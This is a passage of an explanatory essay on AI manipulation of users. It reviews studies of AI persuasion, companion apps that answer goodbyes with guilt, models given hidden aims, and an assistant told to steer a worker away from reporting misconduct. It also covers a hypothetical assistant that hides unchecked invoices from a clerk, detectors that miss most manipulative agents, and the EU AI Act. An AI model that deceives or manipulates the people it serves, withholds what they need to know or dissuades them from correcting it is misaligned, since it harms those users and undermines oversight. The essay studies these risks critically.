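Conversations with AI models can influence people. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities recruited 14,779 British adults and had models talk to them for about seven minutes about a real petition (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). In the second of two experiments, people whom the model had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, with their name and email address, than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The clerk was in a similar position, since she wanted the payments finished and needed only a little persuasion to set aside her doubt.

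*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders on British policy questions and on donations to Save the Children.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, in contrast to persuasion by facts and arguments. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of promoting one option. For half of this group, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

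The model used such tactics in 30.3 per cent of its policy replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. In both cases it changed people's minds about policies and investments more often than the cards did. But using manipulation more heavily often made no significant difference to the outcome, and on supplements the model did worse overall. The researchers therefore measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well it succeeds.

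Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, come closer to the clerk's case because they respond to a person who is about to leave when the company wants them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of the conversation. Five answered an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes with a tactic such as guilt, a teasing hint or a refusal to let the user go. The sixth, an app designed for wellbeing, used no such tactics.

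In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of these replies or a neutral one. On average, people sent 0.23 more messages after the neutral reply, 3.6 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 0.93 after a plea that the chatbot existed only for them. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations, three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

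#### Whether emotion adds anything

Results so far suggest that emotional tactics don't work much better than other kinds. If they did, the clerk would have a special reason to worry about an assistant that reads her mood. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies, including rousing emotion, and each strategy raised petition signing by 16 to 24 points. In the Google DeepMind study, people changed less in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, although this is only a correlation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little compared with using a larger model or training it to persuade.

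These studies mostly tested whether stirring up an emotion helps. The clerk's assistant would instead notice an emotion she already has and time its reply to it. The companion-app experiment shows that timing can matter, but everyone in it said goodbye outright, so the chatbot did not have to detect an emotion.

### How far the studies join up

No study described here covers all five steps. The table shows what each one contributes.

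| Study | Emotion read | Intention inferred | Source of the aim | Effect on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No, but signs of dependence | Not tested | Training | None, users simulated |
| Moore and colleagues | No | No, but beliefs and preferences | Instructions | Yes |
| De Freitas and colleagues | No | No, the user states it | Scripted reply | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Instructions | Yes |
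| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Instructions | Yes |

Williams and colleagues come nearest to showing that an assistant could use a person's emotions against them, because their model developed this aim on its own and adapted its replies to the user. They did not test whether it could do this to real people.

A study that tested these steps together would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give an assistant the payments task, with three unchecked invoices and a deadline, and vary only whether the clerk's message sounds confident or hesitant. If the assistant discloses the unchecked invoices less often when she sounds hesitant, it is using her emotion to decide what to tell her. Repeating the test without the deadline would show whether the aim of meeting it matters. Researchers could then show the replies to real clerks and count how many stop the payments.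 The main difficulty is changing the tone of the message without changing the information in it, since a hesitant remark such as "that total looks high" also gives the assistant a reason to check the total.

### When the assistant serves the employer

It is hard to prove that an assistant has developed an aim that conflicts with a worker's interests by itself, but an employer can easily give it one. Suppose a company tells its HR assistant to settle complaints informally wherever possible. A warehouse worker writes that his supervisor keeps changing his timesheet and that he isn't sure a formal complaint is worth the trouble. The assistant could explain the procedure and the deadline. It could also pick up on his doubt and reply that most people find a quiet chat works better. That reply would follow the company's instruction, even though the instruction didn't mention manipulation.

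The Google DeepMind study suggests that an assistant could realistically use a person's emotions against them. The 8.8 per cent figure came from a model that had a hidden aim and was instructed not to deceive anyone, yet it still sometimes used fear or guilt.

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested a similar case in a small hackathon project. They told an assistant to steer a simulated worker away from reporting unethical behaviour. It praised his father's integrity, warned that he could end up in a dead-end job as a "troublemaker", and then suggested a gentler course that would protect his career and let him keep feeding his dog. Across eight kinds of decision, simulated users accepted the assistant's advice in 36 per cent of cases when it could plan ahead and had an extra turn, compared with 15 per cent in the shortest exchanges.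 No real person took part, and a language model playing a worker may be easier or harder to persuade than a real worker.

An employer may want an assistant to get information from workers as much as to influence them. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Gausen describes games with 16,000 people who had an incentive to keep a secret from any partner that was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. A worker who tells the HR assistant why he is unhappy may also be telling his employer, and he may say more than he would to a manager.

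Developers' rules cover part of this. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, includes "not attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", as Lynch and colleagues quote it. Users are part of that hierarchy, so an assistant that follows the rule should not trick the warehouse worker on his employer's behalf. But it could accurately report that he sounds ready to complain without tricking him. The rule also doesn't cover a colleague whose emails the assistant summarises, because that colleague is not its user. An honest HR assistant would at least tell the worker at the start who can read the conversation.

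### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's ban on emotion inference does not cover this conversation if the worker types, because the Commission limits the ban to biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has no such limit and applies to text as well as voice, and to customers as well as workers.

The article bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under three conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The preamble mentions harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests.

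The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. A companion app that keeps somebody chatting for another minute will not meet it. The clerk's assistant deceived her, but a payment the company can recover next week is probably not significant harm. The article is more likely to apply if an assistant talks a worker out of reporting a dangerous machine and a colleague loses a hand, because harm to another person also counts.

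The meaning of "purposefully" is also unclear. Distorting somebody's behaviour does not have to be the objective, since the effect is enough, but a company could argue that nobody designed a technique that its assistant picked up in training. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so a worker who is merely exhausted or anxious has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

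Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. They count the attempt as a harm too, because it disrespects the person's judgement even when it fails. Their definition is more useful for testing, since a company that tests its model before release can observe attempts but usually not significant harm. The Act's definition is easier to enforce with a large fine.

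### What developers measure

Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it monitors. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an "exploratory" threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro with the method described above, and plans to extend its research to sound, images and models that carry out tasks.

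The threshold is about misuse, so it fits the employer's HR assistant better than an assistant whose conflicting aim came from training. The tests also count eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. Calm reassurance is not among them, so an assistant that told the clerk not to worry about the total could score as free of manipulation.

Other tests share this weakness. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all tested for false statements, while only 18 per cent tested whether an assistant left out something the person needed to know. Only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. An assistant that answered the clerk with a correct remark about quarter-end orders but left out the unchecked invoices would pass most of them.

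### Whether it is too early to act

The best evidence that the concern is premature is an experiment from November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group who had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent.

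The chatbot had few chances to carry out its secret campaign. Four in ten targets never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did see one changed their views only slightly. Targets were also a little more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it. A company that manipulates its users this way risks losing them for very little gain, and an auditor could detect the manipulation by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

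But basic income seldom comes up in conversation, whereas a clerk who doubts the assistant's work has raised the subject herself. The assistant also only has to get her past a moment's hesitation about a task she wants done, rather than change an opinion she has held for years. The experiment shows that slipping politics into ordinary chat works badly, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant defending its own work.

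Manipulation may also be harder to detect at work. When Pi and colleagues used language models to look for manipulation, the models never flagged an honest assistant but missed 73 per cent of the manipulative ones. Scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 reduced the share missed to 20 per cent. People who use an assistant at work may be unable to switch to another, which would weaken the commercial penalty for manipulation.

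Another reason to start now, according to Gausen, is that influencing people is a step in many other scenarios, including those in which people lose control of an AI system. A system that nobody can correct is dangerous partly because it can persuade people not to correct it.

The evidence justifies simple precautions that would be useful even if the assistant were careless rather than manipulative. The clerk should be able to hold the payments in the banking software without going through the assistant. She should also be able to see, in a log the assistant cannot edit, which invoices it checked, so that her decision does not depend on how it answers her. The evidence does not justify treating every sympathetic reply as a threat, and an assistant that could not recognize hesitation would be worse at its job.
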